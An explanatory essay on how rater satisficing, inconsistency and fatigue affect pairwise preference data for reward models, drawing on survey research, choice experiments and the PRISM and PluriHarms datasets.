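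Offering a "can't decide" option to collect honest indifference has had disappointing results in surveys. Krosnick found that a no-opinion option reduced the number of opinions about fictitious things without making the remaining answers more reliable. People chose the option more often late in a questionnaire, which suggests that some used it to avoid thinking. When researchers pressed them for an answer, their answers were often valid and predicted other things about them. A tie button for raters would probably collect the same mixture of real ties and avoided work. Developers would then lose some real preferences if they discarded every recorded tie, and would sometimes be wrong if they treated every tie as indifference.

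### When a coin flip does no harm

A random choice on a close comparison does not always lose information, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a probability of one half at a true tie. If a rater has read both responses and found them equally good, paying the rater to think for another ten minutes instead of flipping a coin would achieve nothing.

A coin flip is harmless only if the rater compares the responses first. A rater who flips as soon as a query looks difficult produces the same 50/50 record as a careful rater at a true tie, but not on the queries around it. On the earlier trade-off tie between completeness and clarity, a rater with weights of (1.1, 0.9) should pick the more complete response 60% of the time, and one with weights of (0.9, 1.1) should pick it 40% of the time. If both flip a coin because the choice looks hard, both pick it 50% of the time, so we can't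 tell them apart from their answers, and the query yields no information instead of the 0.028 bits it yields with careful raters.

Satisficing can therefore add more randomness than the model accounts for, as it does here, or replace the rater's preference with a shortcut that favors one kind of response.

When two responses are truly tied, always choosing the longer one does more harm than answering at random. If 20% of raters flip coins without reading and the rest find the responses equal, the split stays at 50/50 and the estimated difference is correctly zero. If the same 20% always choose the longer response, it wins 60% of the votes and the model overrates it by 0.41 units. Adding more raters with the same habit reduces the model's uncertainty without correcting the error. Reinforcement learning can then reward the language model for writing longer responses that nobody prefers.

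The same habit is less likely to change which response wins when the choice is clear. If the shorter response is better by 2 units and 20% of raters always choose the longer one, the shorter response still gets 70% of the votes. The estimated difference falls from 2 to 0.87, but its sign is right. In a near-tie, the other raters split almost evenly, so a shortcut can decide which response wins. A method that seeks out near-ties therefore gives shortcuts more influence over the results.

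### What checks on raters can detect

Developers can look for low effort by repeating queries, swapping the order of responses, timing answers and adding questions with known answers, though each check detects only some shortcuts.

Repeated queries expose raters who answer at random, if the correct choice is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that the rater doesn't answer from memory. They estimate that a repeat rate of 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20, the measured agreement rate has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot a rater who guesses all the time but not one who guesses occasionally.

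Repeating a query reveals almost nothing about a rater's effort when the two options are nearly tied. A careful rater with a value difference of 0.4 gives the same answer twice 52% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin does so 50% of the time. It would take about 2,600 repeated queries for that gap to reach twice its standard error. A developer can measure effort on easy queries and assume that it carries over to hard ones, but it may not, because satisficing theory predicts that raters satisfice more on harder questions.

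A rater can also be consistent without making an effort, for example by always choosing the longer response. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* reports that quick, good-enough answers can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. The study randomly assigned students and paid online respondents to survey formats intended to differ in difficulty.

Showing a pair again with the order of the responses swapped catches raters who always click on the same side, because they contradict their earlier choice every time. If the order stayed the same, they would look perfectly consistent. Swapping doesn't catch raters who always choose the longer response, since they pick the same one in either order. To catch them, a developer needs pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

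Very short answer times are good evidence that a rater didn't read the responses. At 300 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes two minutes, so a rater who chooses after ten seconds can't have read both in full. Long answer times are much weaker evidence that a rater did read, because the rater may have been taking a break or waiting for a chatbot. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers cited unusually fast completion as a sign. Subtler timing patterns are harder to interpret. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* follows up an earlier warning, based on response times, that bots may have entered a dataset from Prolific. It accepts a critic's demonstration that these patterns weren't enough to establish that bots were present.

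Attention checks are queries with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a sensible response and gibberish. A rater who guesses on every query has a 3% chance of passing five checks, and one who guesses on a fifth of queries has a 59% chance. Weak satisficers should pass easily, since even a quick look is enough. Chatbots should pass too, as Xu and Malkin describe them as arguably better than people at typical attention checks.

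### Inconsistent ratings in two RLHF datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues used checks of this kind on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100.

Some PRISM raters happened to score the same response to the same prompt more than once, and the team found 44 cases in which a rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences the rater had constructed on the spot, four as signs of confusion or careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

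These labels are interpretations. The team classified inconsistent scores as non-attitudes when it judged that the content, such as a greeting, gave no one a plausible reason for a preference. A bored rater who moved the slider without reading would produce the same inconsistent scores. Because the team examined only inconsistent cases, the percentages also don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

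PluriHarms compared ratings on three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the comparisons, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One pair asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, so many raters apparently thought the first sounded worse. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app. Its two wordings had almost the same average, 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. A shared reaction to the wording could explain the reactor ratings but not the app ratings, where the individual differences cancelled out.

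The paper's two main figures come from another measure of inconsistency. The team grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings had some structure.

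Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other raters did. The abstract describes this gap between the two groups as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters, but if the groups are the same size, removing the inconsistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure needs a similar correction. For each prompt, the team repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting any rating above 50 as a yes. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips amount to 11%, and the published 18.6% seems to be the two counts added together. Some verdicts would also flip if the team split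 the raters at random, because prompts with an average rating near 50 can easily go either way, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of carelessness. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones will give varied ratings within the privacy theme, which the ratio counts as inconsistency. A rater who gives 90 to anything that sounds dangerous and 5 to everything else will look consistent, though a strong satisficer might use just this sort of shortcut. The more consistent half could therefore include some of the least careful raters.

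Ghafouri and colleagues argue that their results don't simply reflect low effort, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered unambiguous items consistently, and because it varied with wording and content. This rules out a few people clicking at random throughout, but not weak satisficing, which should also produce good answers to easy items and careless ones to hard items. Real ambivalence would produce the same pattern. An experiment that gave some raters a stronger reason to take care could help separate these explanations, because extra effort should reduce carelessness more than it reduces ambivalence.

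None of these percentages is a lapse rate for preference queries. They come mostly from ratings of single items, and a rater who gives a response 60 points on Monday and 80 on Tuesday may prefer it to the same alternative on both days. Also, no algorithm selected the items for being close calls. Raters could be more inconsistent on selected near-ties than they were in these datasets, and some of that inconsistency would be the harmless kind that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for.

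## Do statistically efficient comparisons make people less consistent?

Choice experiments can separate the inconsistency that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from any additional inconsistency. The researcher controls how the options differ and can randomly assign one group a more statistically efficient set of questions than another. If people answer harder questions less consistently than the model predicts, the group with the more efficient questions should follow its preferences less closely, even after the analyst adjusts for how close the options were in value.

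### How a scale parameter measures consistency

Researchers measure choice consistency with a scale parameter, λ, which multiplies the difference in value between the options:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)).

When λ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the options differ by 1, a respondent picks the better one 73% of the time when λ is 1, 62% when it is 0.5, and 50% when it is zero. At an exact tie the prediction is 50% whatever λ is, so hesitating over a near-tie does not by itself lower λ. A low λ means people choose more randomly than the closeness of the options can explain. λ plays the same role as the attention factor β in Xing's model.

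As with β, we can estimate only the product of λ and the weights from choices. Suppose the estimated weights for completeness and clarity are (2, 2) in one group and (1.5, 1.5) in another. The group with the lower estimates may care less about both qualities, or it may care just as much and choose less consistently.

Randomly assigning people to the questions avoids this problem, because the two groups should then have the same tastes on average. A proportional fall in all the weights must therefore come from the questions. If the weights fall unequally, say to (2, 1), a change in scale can't explain it, so the questions have changed what people paid attention to.

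Disagreement between people can also look like inconsistency. Suppose half of the respondents have weights of (1.5, 0.5), the other half have (0.5, 1.5), and everyone follows their own weights with λ = 1. An analyst who pools their answers and assigns everyone the average weights, (1, 1), will estimate λ as 0.84 from the query (2, 0) and as 0.68 from the query (4, 0). When the options differ more, the two halves differ more in how strongly they prefer one option over the other, and efficient designs tend to use options that differ a lot. Consistency can therefore appear to fall in a pooled analysis even though no individual has become less consistent.

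### Forty-four experiments

*Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) tested whether optimal designs have drawbacks, using 44 experiments on two product categories that varied the number of attributes and the differences between attribute levels. Respondents answered less consistently as statistical efficiency rose, whether the products had few attributes or many. The relationship remained statistically significant when the analysis allowed preferences to differ between people, so those differences are unlikely to fully explain it.

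However, efficiency can rise for different reasons. Two members of the team, Deborah Street and Leonie Burgess, developed a well-known family of designs that are optimal if every weight is zero. These designs gain efficiency only by making the options differ more. The 44 experiments varied those differences directly, so they are probably better evidence about pairs that differ in many ways than about pairs that are close in value.

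### Making the comparison easier

A Dutch experiment shows how much more consistently people choose when the options differ in fewer ways. In *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) asked each of 3,320 adults recruited online to choose 21 times between two hypothetical states of health. Each state combined five attributes (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression), each at one of five levels from no problems to the most severe.

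The team randomly assigned people to five versions of the survey. In two of them, the options had no attribute level in common. The other three used level overlap, giving both options the same value on three of the five attributes in every pair, which left two differences to weigh. The team used D-efficiency to optimise both sets of questions, so the overlapping set was the best available under that restriction. Some versions also had a visual cue, either shades of purple that darkened as a health problem got worse or highlighting on the attributes that differed.

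| Level overlap | Visual cue | Scale parameter | Dropped out during the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 13.7% |
| None | Shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| Three of five attributes | None | 1.00 | 9.6% |
| Three of five attributes | Highlighting | 1.23 | 8.2% |
| Three of five attributes | Shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% |

The scale parameters are relative to an average of 1 across the five versions. They imply that when two health states differ in value by 1, people pick the better one 68% of the time with neither overlap nor cues, 73% with overlap alone, and 78% with overlap and purple shading. For a difference of 2, the figures are 82%, 88% and 92%. People also found the overlapping questions somewhat easier. Their agreement that they "could easily" choose rose from 3.9 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale with overlap alone.

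Purple shading without overlap reduced the number of dropouts but did not make choices more consistent. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, in *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, estimated how many attributes people took into account under the same five conditions. The average was two out of five with neither aid, three with either overlap or colour, and four with both. They inferred these numbers from a statistical model of the choices, without tracking where people looked. If these estimates are right, people with colour alone considered one more attribute than people with neither aid but chose no more consistently. This suggests that noticing a difference and weighing it against the others are separate difficulties.

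The estimates of scale assume that people had the same average tastes in every version. Jonker and colleagues relaxed this assumption and reached the same conclusions, but found small changes in taste. Without overlap, people gave more weight to the first and last attributes on the list. The comparison may also understate the benefit of overlap, because the scale parameters describe only people who completed the choices. More people abandoned the harder versions, and if the least careful were the most likely to leave, the remaining answers were better than they would have been if everyone had finished.

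Consistency did not decline over the 21 choices in any version. In the versions without overlap it rose, starting about a fifth below each version's average over the first three choices, perhaps because people were still learning how to answer. More than half of those who quit during the choices did so within the first three. The difficulty therefore appeared at the start rather than building up as people tired, although a few background questions after the 7th and 14th choices may have served as breaks.

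Some market research supports these results. Sawtooth Software's *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Chrzan and Yardley in which overlap also reduced response error and led people to consider more attributes. Sawtooth sells software for building such surveys, so it has an interest in recommending better designs, but no obvious reason to prefer overlap to the alternatives.

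### Choosing on one attribute

Some people avoid hard trade-offs by choosing on a single attribute. In a survey about end-of-life care, 525 people each completed two choice experiments. One had eight questions from a design that was 100% efficient by the zero-weight standard and used only the best and worst levels of each attribute. Sixty per cent of respondents answered all eight on the basis of a single attribute, usually by choosing the cheapest care plan. The other experiment had four questions from a less efficient design, which gave people less need to weigh every attribute. In that experiment, a third of the single-attribute respondents, or 20% of the whole sample, traded one attribute against another at least once.

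The efficient questions plausibly pushed a fifth of the sample into a shortcut they did not need on easier ones, but a stable preference could produce the same switch. Questions built from the best and worst levels have the largest possible price gap. Someone may refuse to pay $10,000 more for better care but gladly pay $2,000, so a narrower gap would change the answer without any change in effort. One careless click in four questions would also count as giving up the shortcut. The other two-thirds kept to a single attribute even when the questions were easier, so many of them may have cared about cost above everything else.

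Single-attribute choice also occurs in other surveys. *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) cites work by Louviere in which substantial numbers of people always chose the option with a particular level of one attribute, such as the lowest price. Louviere linked this habit to optimal designs in general.

Ribeiro and colleagues then looked for traces of such rules in surveys about carbon taxes, solar panels, flights and pizza. They randomly assigned Australians to 130 designs, with about 50 people on each. For each person, they checked whether any set of weights could reproduce every choice. Anyone who always takes the cheapest option passes this test, but so does a careful person with firm preferences. Someone answering at random can also pass, and would do so half the time in one small example with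 four questions. The team therefore adjusted for the pass rate that random answers would produce under each design.

More people passed when the options differed on more attributes. The effect was statistically significant for carbon taxes and solar panels, but smaller and not significant for flights and pizza. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that some designs make simple rules easier to apply, since "take the cheapest" always gives an answer if no two options cost the same.

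This seems to contradict Louviere and colleagues, who found that efficient designs made people less consistent. Both findings can be true if people respond to difficulty differently. Those who keep weighing every attribute make more mistakes, while those who fall back on one attribute become perfectly predictable. Consistency scores won't reveal this shortcut and may even improve because of it.

The two responses also do different kinds of harm. In the earlier choice between two buses, the faster one costs $2 more and saves 15 minutes. If commuters value a minute at 20 cents, the time saved is worth $3 to them, so the faster bus is better by $1. If a dollar is worth one unit of value, 73% choose it.

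If their consistency halves, the share who choose the fast bus falls to 62%. The weights on time and money estimated from a full survey would both fall by half, but their ratio would stay the same, so the analyst would still conclude that a minute is worth 20 cents. Extra respondents will make up for the lost precision.

Suppose instead that 40% of commuters take the cheaper bus without looking at the times, and the rest choose as before. The fast bus now gets only 44% of the choices. An analyst who knows the weight commuters put on money will conclude that a minute is worth about 12 cents, and will recommend the slow bus to people who would be better off on the fast one. A larger survey won't remove this bias, and estimates of how much efficiency a design loses to noise don't include it.

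### Trials where efficiency cost little

Not every trial found a large penalty. *An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences* (Maddala, Phillips and Johnson, 2003) reports a trial in which 353 people compared HIV tests described by six attributes. All six could differ in one version of the questions, while an average of two were the same in the other. The overlap did not significantly improve consistency, perceived difficulty or fatigue, although several results leaned in the expected direction. The two versions produced different stated preferences.

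*Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity* compares two versions of a survey, one with more overlap than the other, each given to a separate sample at four HIV testing sites in San Francisco. It concludes that the version with less overlap gained more from its statistical efficiency than it lost to any extra measurement error. It too found that the design affected the results, because personal characteristics had different effects on willingness to pay in the two samples. The survey appears to be the one that Maddala and colleagues analysed, so the two papers should probably count as one piece of evidence.

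A larger trial supports the same conclusion. Bridges, Prior and colleagues (2013), in *Overlap and the Efficiency of Discrete-Choice Experiments*, randomly assigned a national sample of Americans to one of two sets of questions about taking part in genetic research, one with overlap and one without. They analysed 504 people on each set. Every option had six attributes with three levels each. Estimated weights were 6% larger with overlap, but the confidence interval ran from 5% smaller to 18% larger, so there was no clear difference in scale. Based on the results, the set without overlap was still more efficient, by a factor of 1.21.

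In theory, that factor should have been 1.5. Less consistent answers may explain some of the shortfall, but the planned figure probably assumed that all weights were zero, and real weights would have changed it anyway. The first analysis also assumed that everyone shared the same preferences. When Bridges and colleagues used models that let preferences vary between people, they did find a statistically significant difference between the two sets.

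The amount of overlap may explain much of the disagreement between these trials and the Dutch one. Jonker and colleagues made three of five attributes match, leaving two differences per pair. Maddala and colleagues made two of six match, leaving four. Bridges and colleagues included every combination of levels, so an attribute would have matched about a third of the time, again leaving about four. Going from six differences to four may not help much if four are still too many to weigh at once. Jonker and colleagues suspect that the best amount lies between the small overlap in the HIV survey and the larger overlap in their own, which may have given up more statistical efficiency than necessary.

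Other trials compared different definitions of efficiency. Yao, Scarpa and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Design Criteria and Their Behavioural Efficiency*, surveyed New Zealanders about protecting threatened native species in commercial forests. Respondents seemed to ignore fewer attributes with a Bayesian D-efficient design than with an orthogonal design or one that maximises the differences between options.

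This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that efficiency harms attention. It makes more sense if what matters is how many attributes differ between the options, because a designer who has some idea of the weights need not make the options differ on every attribute. But that doesn't explain why the Bayesian design also did better than the orthogonal one. The Dutch experiment with purple shading also showed that people who ignore fewer attributes don't necessarily choose more consistently.

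*Will the alphabet soup of design criteria affect discrete choice experiment results?* (Olsen and Meyerhoff, 2017) compared four designs in a survey about ground beef. All four performed well statistically, but their estimates of willingness to pay differed significantly in several cases. If the designs had differed only in how much random error they caused, the estimates should have agreed apart from sampling error, because willingness to pay is a ratio of weights and the scale parameter cancels out. A developer can't determine from the efficiency figures which design gives the right estimates.

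### Closeness, differences or reading

An efficient pair of options may be hard to compare because the options are close in value, differ in many ways, or take a long time to read. A developer who wants informative queries that people can answer needs to know which of these to avoid.

Making the options close in value seems to be enough to make people somewhat less consistent. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a 2005 health survey by Viney, Savage and Louviere that compared an orthogonal design, a random design and a utility-balanced design, in which neither option should be clearly better. The estimated tastes were the same in all three, but people answered the balanced questions more randomly. This randomness was in addition to the even splits that near-ties produce, which the scale parameter already allows for.

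The evidence about trade-offs is stronger, because one recent study varied them while controlling for closeness. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024, updated October 2026), Shubatt and Yang asked people to choose the cheaper of two phone plans for a customer with a known budget and data use. Each plan had between two and four fees. Participants earned more for picking the cheaper plan, so the researchers knew each option's value and could identify every mistake. Each participant made 50 choices, including ten repeated problems.

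Shubatt and Yang measure the difficulty of a pair by dividing its net difference in value by the sum of all the separate advantages and disadvantages. For two attributes the ratio is

|w₁x₁ + w₂x₂| / (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂|).

The ratio equals 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on everything, and approaches zero when large advantages on each side nearly cancel out. In one of their examples, a plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One alternative costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 plus $1.60. A customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month would save about $11.30 with either alternative. But the ratio is 0.99 for the first, whose monthly fee is only five cents higher, and 0.21 for the second, whose much higher monthly fee offsets much of the savings on data.

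Participants contradicted their earlier answer about 5% of the time when a problem had almost no trade-off, and more than four times as often when the trade-offs were strongest. They also took longer, felt less certain and made more mistakes on problems with stronger trade-offs. All of these relationships were unchanged after controlling for the exact difference in cost. The same pattern appeared when people chose between lotteries and between payments at different dates, although the researchers had to estimate the values in those choices.

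For queries about completeness and clarity, Bradley-Terry predicts equal accuracy for a rater with weights of (1.5, 0.5) who faces the trade-off (2, −2) and a rater with weights of (1, 1) who faces the clear choice (2, 0). Shubatt and Yang would expect the first rater to make more mistakes, because the ratio is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second. The trade-off, which is the most informative query in that example, is therefore harder than the formula implies, even for a rater with a clear preference.

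The ratio model also casts doubt on the benefit of more extreme trade-offs. If choices depend only on the ratio, doubling every difference between two options has no effect, because its numerator and denominator both double. Replacing (2, −2) with (10, −10) therefore leaves raters' accuracy unchanged, whereas under Bradley-Terry it made them much more accurate. The ratio model can't be right for very small differences between written responses, which people may not notice, but it explained 70% of the predictable variation in the phone-plan choices.

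The number of differences probably matters partly because more differences create more chances for conflict. If each difference were equally likely to favour either option, all the differences would favour the same option in half of the pairs with two differences, but in only one in 16 of the pairs with five. A pair with many differences can still be easy if they all favour the same option.

The amount of text seems to affect consistency less than the number of differences does, at least in a table. Jonker and colleagues showed all five attributes in every version, so overlap reduced the number of differences without shortening the text. *Do framing and attribute number influence choice consistency* (2025) separates the two more directly in a survey on health plans that cover diabetes treatments. Adding health outcomes for other people had no detectable effect on consistency when those outcomes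 were equal across plans. Consistency fell significantly when outcomes for the respondent and for others both differed across plans. On the usual reading of the model's coefficient, it fell by about 25%, close to the gap between the Dutch versions with and without overlap.

That comparison may not isolate the effect of the number of differences, because unequal outcomes for oneself and for others raise a moral question that people may waver over. Another experiment in the same survey added an attribute and found no significant effect on consistency overall, but an alternative analysis found lower consistency in a group that made up two-thirds of respondents.

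A better test would compare two ways of simplifying a question, both described in *Testing Alternative Partial Profile Conjoint Methods* (Chrzan, 2025). A survey can leave out some attributes, which reduces both the differences between the options and the amount of reading, or it can show every attribute but make some of them the same across the options, which reduces only the differences. If people were equally consistent under both, the amount of reading would not be the problem.

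### From attribute tables to free text

Raters who compare chatbot responses have to find the differences before they can weigh them, without a table to help. In the Dutch experiment, highlighting the differences raised the scale parameter from 1.00 to 1.23, even though finding two differences in a five-row table takes only seconds. Finding them in two 300-word responses is much harder, so the loss of consistency could well be larger for free text than for health states.

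The finding that matching attributes add little burden is the least likely to carry over to free text. In a table, respondents can spot matching attributes at a glance and skip them. But two responses that a language model writes separately will usually differ in wording throughout, even where they make the same points, so a rater has to read both to discover that they agree. Reading can therefore be a real burden in free text even if it was a minor one in a table. A rater may also have to check whether a response's claims are true, whereas respondents can take a table's contents as given.

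Raters who pick the longer or better formatted response are choosing by a single attribute, as some survey respondents do. In a survey, overlap can block this shortcut, because a respondent who cares only about price has to look at something else when the prices match. Two responses of equal length would have the same effect on a rater who goes by length. But developers sometimes want raters to let one attribute decide. If one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, a rater is right to reject it regardless of its clarity and tone.

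As with uneven attention, the danger for a reward model is that raters become less consistent on only some queries. Selecting informative queries can easily cause this, since developers usually mix them with ordinary ones. If λ is 1 on the ordinary queries and 0.75 on the selected ones, a model that assumes a single scale will underestimate differences in value on the selected queries by about a quarter.

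Raters also differ from the respondents in most of these surveys, who were members of the public answering hypothetical questions for little or no money. Raters may have training, written guidelines and an employer who checks their work. Jonker and colleagues compare their results with an earlier survey on a Dutch scientific panel, which used overlap and purple shading and asked 28 questions instead of 21. Only 1% of its participants dropped out, against 7.3% in the matching version of their own survey. They suspect that the type of panel and the pay explain the gap, since the scientific panel paid several euros and theirs less than one. Better pay may also improve the answers, but it makes people less likely to quit, so a contractor who needs the money and finds the questions too hard is more likely than a survey respondent to stay and guess.

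## Fatigue from long comparisons and long sessions

Raters who keep answering hard questions may get worse at them. Fatigue is a decline in answer quality caused by work already done in the session, so a mistake on a difficult pair is due to fatigue only if the rater would have judged the same pair correctly after less work. In the Dutch survey of health states, people chose at least as consistently at the end of 21 choices as at the start, but a contractor may compare responses for a whole working day.

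### What a random order can show

Boredom is a loss of interest rather than of mental capacity. Rest should help a tired rater, and a change of task should help a bored one. Both conditions make choices more random, which lowers the scale parameter λ in a choice experiment. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, treat them as one effect because choices alone don't show which one is present. Learning raises λ, as people work out what to look for and how much each difference matters to them. Researchers observe only the net effect, so if practice would raise λ by 10% over a session and tiredness would lower it by 10%, λ hardly changes and the rater appears not to have tired.

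Difficulty can also look like fatigue if queries get harder during a session. An algorithm that selects informative queries tends to produce this pattern because it selects more near-ties as it learns. Even a tireless rater will then pick the better option less often late in the session. Estimating λ accounts for the closeness of the options, but not for other sources of difficulty, such as opposing advantages or long texts.

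Giving each rater the same queries in a different random order solves this problem. Every position in the sequence then has the same mix of easy and hard queries on average, so a change in λ between the first position and the last must come from the queries the rater has already answered. Without a random order, a researcher has to adjust for difficulty with a statistical model, and the result depends on how accurate that model is. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue randomized the order.

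Even randomizing the order of comparisons can't fully separate the effects of tiredness from those of learning. Timing provides some evidence, since people should learn fastest at the start. A break also helps distinguish the two, because it should relieve tiredness without erasing what people have learned.

### Thirty choices between candidates

Political scientists have tested fatigue with unusually long choice experiments. In *Beyond the breaking point?* (2019), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues studied how much information people can handle in one comparison. For a companion study of how many comparisons people can make, the same team recruited 4,921 people on Mechanical Turk, who earned $1.25 each, and 1,613 through a survey company. Each person chose 30 times between two hypothetical candidates for US president, described by 4 to 20 attributes. The computer generated the candidates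 at random, so late pairs were no harder than early ones on average.

Each table included the candidates' party and education. If people stopped paying attention, these attributes should have had less influence on their choices. The Mechanical Turk results were:

| Measure | First choice | Second choice | Thirtieth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of party (percentage points) | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
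| Effect of education (percentage points) | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Variation in choices explained by both | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.5% |

Most of the decline came between the first choice and the second, which is too early for fatigue. From the second to the thirtieth, the effect of education fell by 1.2 points. Each estimate has a standard error of about one point, so the effect may have declined slightly over that stretch, but it did not collapse. Hardly anyone on Mechanical Turk quit, so careless people dropping out can't explain the stability. The survey company's respondents, who generally take fewer surveys, showed the same pattern.

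The average could stay steady even if tired people took a shortcut. They might choose by party alone, which would keep the effect of party high. But then other attributes, such as education, age, military service and policy positions, should have mattered less and less. The team found that their effects held up as well.

### Up to sixteen choices between journeys

Much of the worry about fatigue in choice experiments comes from a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people made up to 16 choices and λ fell significantly as they went on. Daly later checked this result with Hess and Hensher, using five travel surveys from four countries. All five surveys had shuffled the order of the choices.

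| Survey group | Choices per person | λ on the last choice (first = 1) | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 1 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 2 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta toll lanes, sample 3 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| British rail travel | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 | No |
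| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.09 | No |

The fifth survey, of 304 commuters in another Australian city, also showed no sign of fatigue over 16 choices. Allowing λ to change during a survey barely changed the estimated value of travel time in any of the five.

The one apparent decline, among Danish non-commuters, is misleading. Their λ dropped to 0.35 on the second choice and then partly recovered. But on the first choice, they picked the left-hand option so often that travel time had no statistically significant influence. This made those choices predictable, which raised λ without improving the answers.

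Small samples make the individual figures unreliable. Among the 205 non-commuters in Sydney, λ rose from 0.81 on the fourth choice to 1.54 on the fifth. Data this noisy could hide a mild decline, though probably not a steep one that appeared in every survey.

Hess and colleagues suggest that Bradley and Daly's result came from an unusual procedure. Each person saw pairs drawn from the same nine options until the researchers could infer a complete ranking, so options may have come up repeatedly. The later pairs may also have been harder to compare. If the procedure skipped pairs whose order it could already infer, those left for the end would mostly have been close neighbours in the ranking. Either explanation should concern AI developers, because raters who rank up to nine responses to one prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, also see the same options repeatedly.

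The other studies that Hess and colleagues review had mixed results. Several found that consistency improved over the first six to ten choices, and in two of these it then declined. An experiment with 96 choices also suggested that consistency rose and then fell. Another study found that, compared with people who made five choices, those who made nine were more consistent and those who made 17 were slightly less consistent.

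Sawtooth Software's *Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024) describes three studies with 32 choices per person. The researchers asked people how tired they were, included trap questions, and measured how well a model fitted the choices. They found some fatigue but concluded that it mattered little in practice.

### Evidence of decline in longer questionnaires

Ordinary questionnaires give more reason for concern. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people in Croatia that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and put blocks of questions in random order. Of the people told 10 minutes, 75% started the survey, compared with 65% of those told 20 minutes and 62% of those told 30. People answered the same questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly when those questions came later in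 the survey.

Faster responses, shorter written answers and identical ratings for consecutive items are signs of lower effort, but they are not direct evidence of wrong answers. People used to a questionnaire may answer faster without any loss of quality. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the other two signs.

In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in household interviews. They interviewed about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi, most of them twice, in sessions that averaged about two and a half hours. They randomized the order of three blocks of questions, which could move a section by up to half an hour. The section on household assets, for example, began an average of 77 to 106 minutes into the interview, depending on the version.

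An extra hour of prior interviewing reduced the number of items people reported by 26 to 64% in four of five categories when interviewers asked open-ended questions, such as how many times someone had given money to others. When interviewers read out a fixed list, the number fell by 10 to 19% in four of nine categories and changed little or not at all in the rest. Reported food spending fell by 25%.

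The hourly figures are extrapolations, because the random order moved sections by half an hour at most. The differences between versions were at most about half the hourly figures. The reordered sections also started about 80 minutes into the interview, so the figures don't cover the first hour. But the team found effects of similar size in phone surveys that lasted only 30 to 40 minutes.

A longer questionnaire does not always produce worse answers. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,000 Austrian households to a survey they expected to take either 35 or 50 minutes. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than expected. The longer version had 92 more questions, but people skipped an average of 3.4 of the 121 questions used for the comparison, against 3.2 in the shorter version. Near the end, both groups rated 21 statements about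 personal values, and their ratings were equally varied. The main drawback of the longer version was its lower response rate, 34% against 38%.

This experiment compared a long questionnaire with a fairly long one, so it would miss any fatigue that sets in early and then levels off. People also filled in the survey at home and could take breaks, unlike someone with an interviewer waiting for the next answer.

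### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people gain by answering poorly. In the African interviews, someone who said they had given no money to anyone avoided the follow-up questions about each gift. In a choice experiment, picking candidate A brings up the next pair just as quickly as picking candidate B, so people can save time only by thinking less about each choice.

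Jeong and colleagues doubt that deliberate skipping fully explains the decline in reporting. Respondents had already completed several rounds before the team randomised the order of the phone surveys, so they should have known which answers led to more questions. Anyone who wanted to avoid those questions could have done so from the start of the call, but reporting still declined as it went on. The team takes this as evidence of mental strain, though respondents may also have become more willing to use a familiar shortcut.

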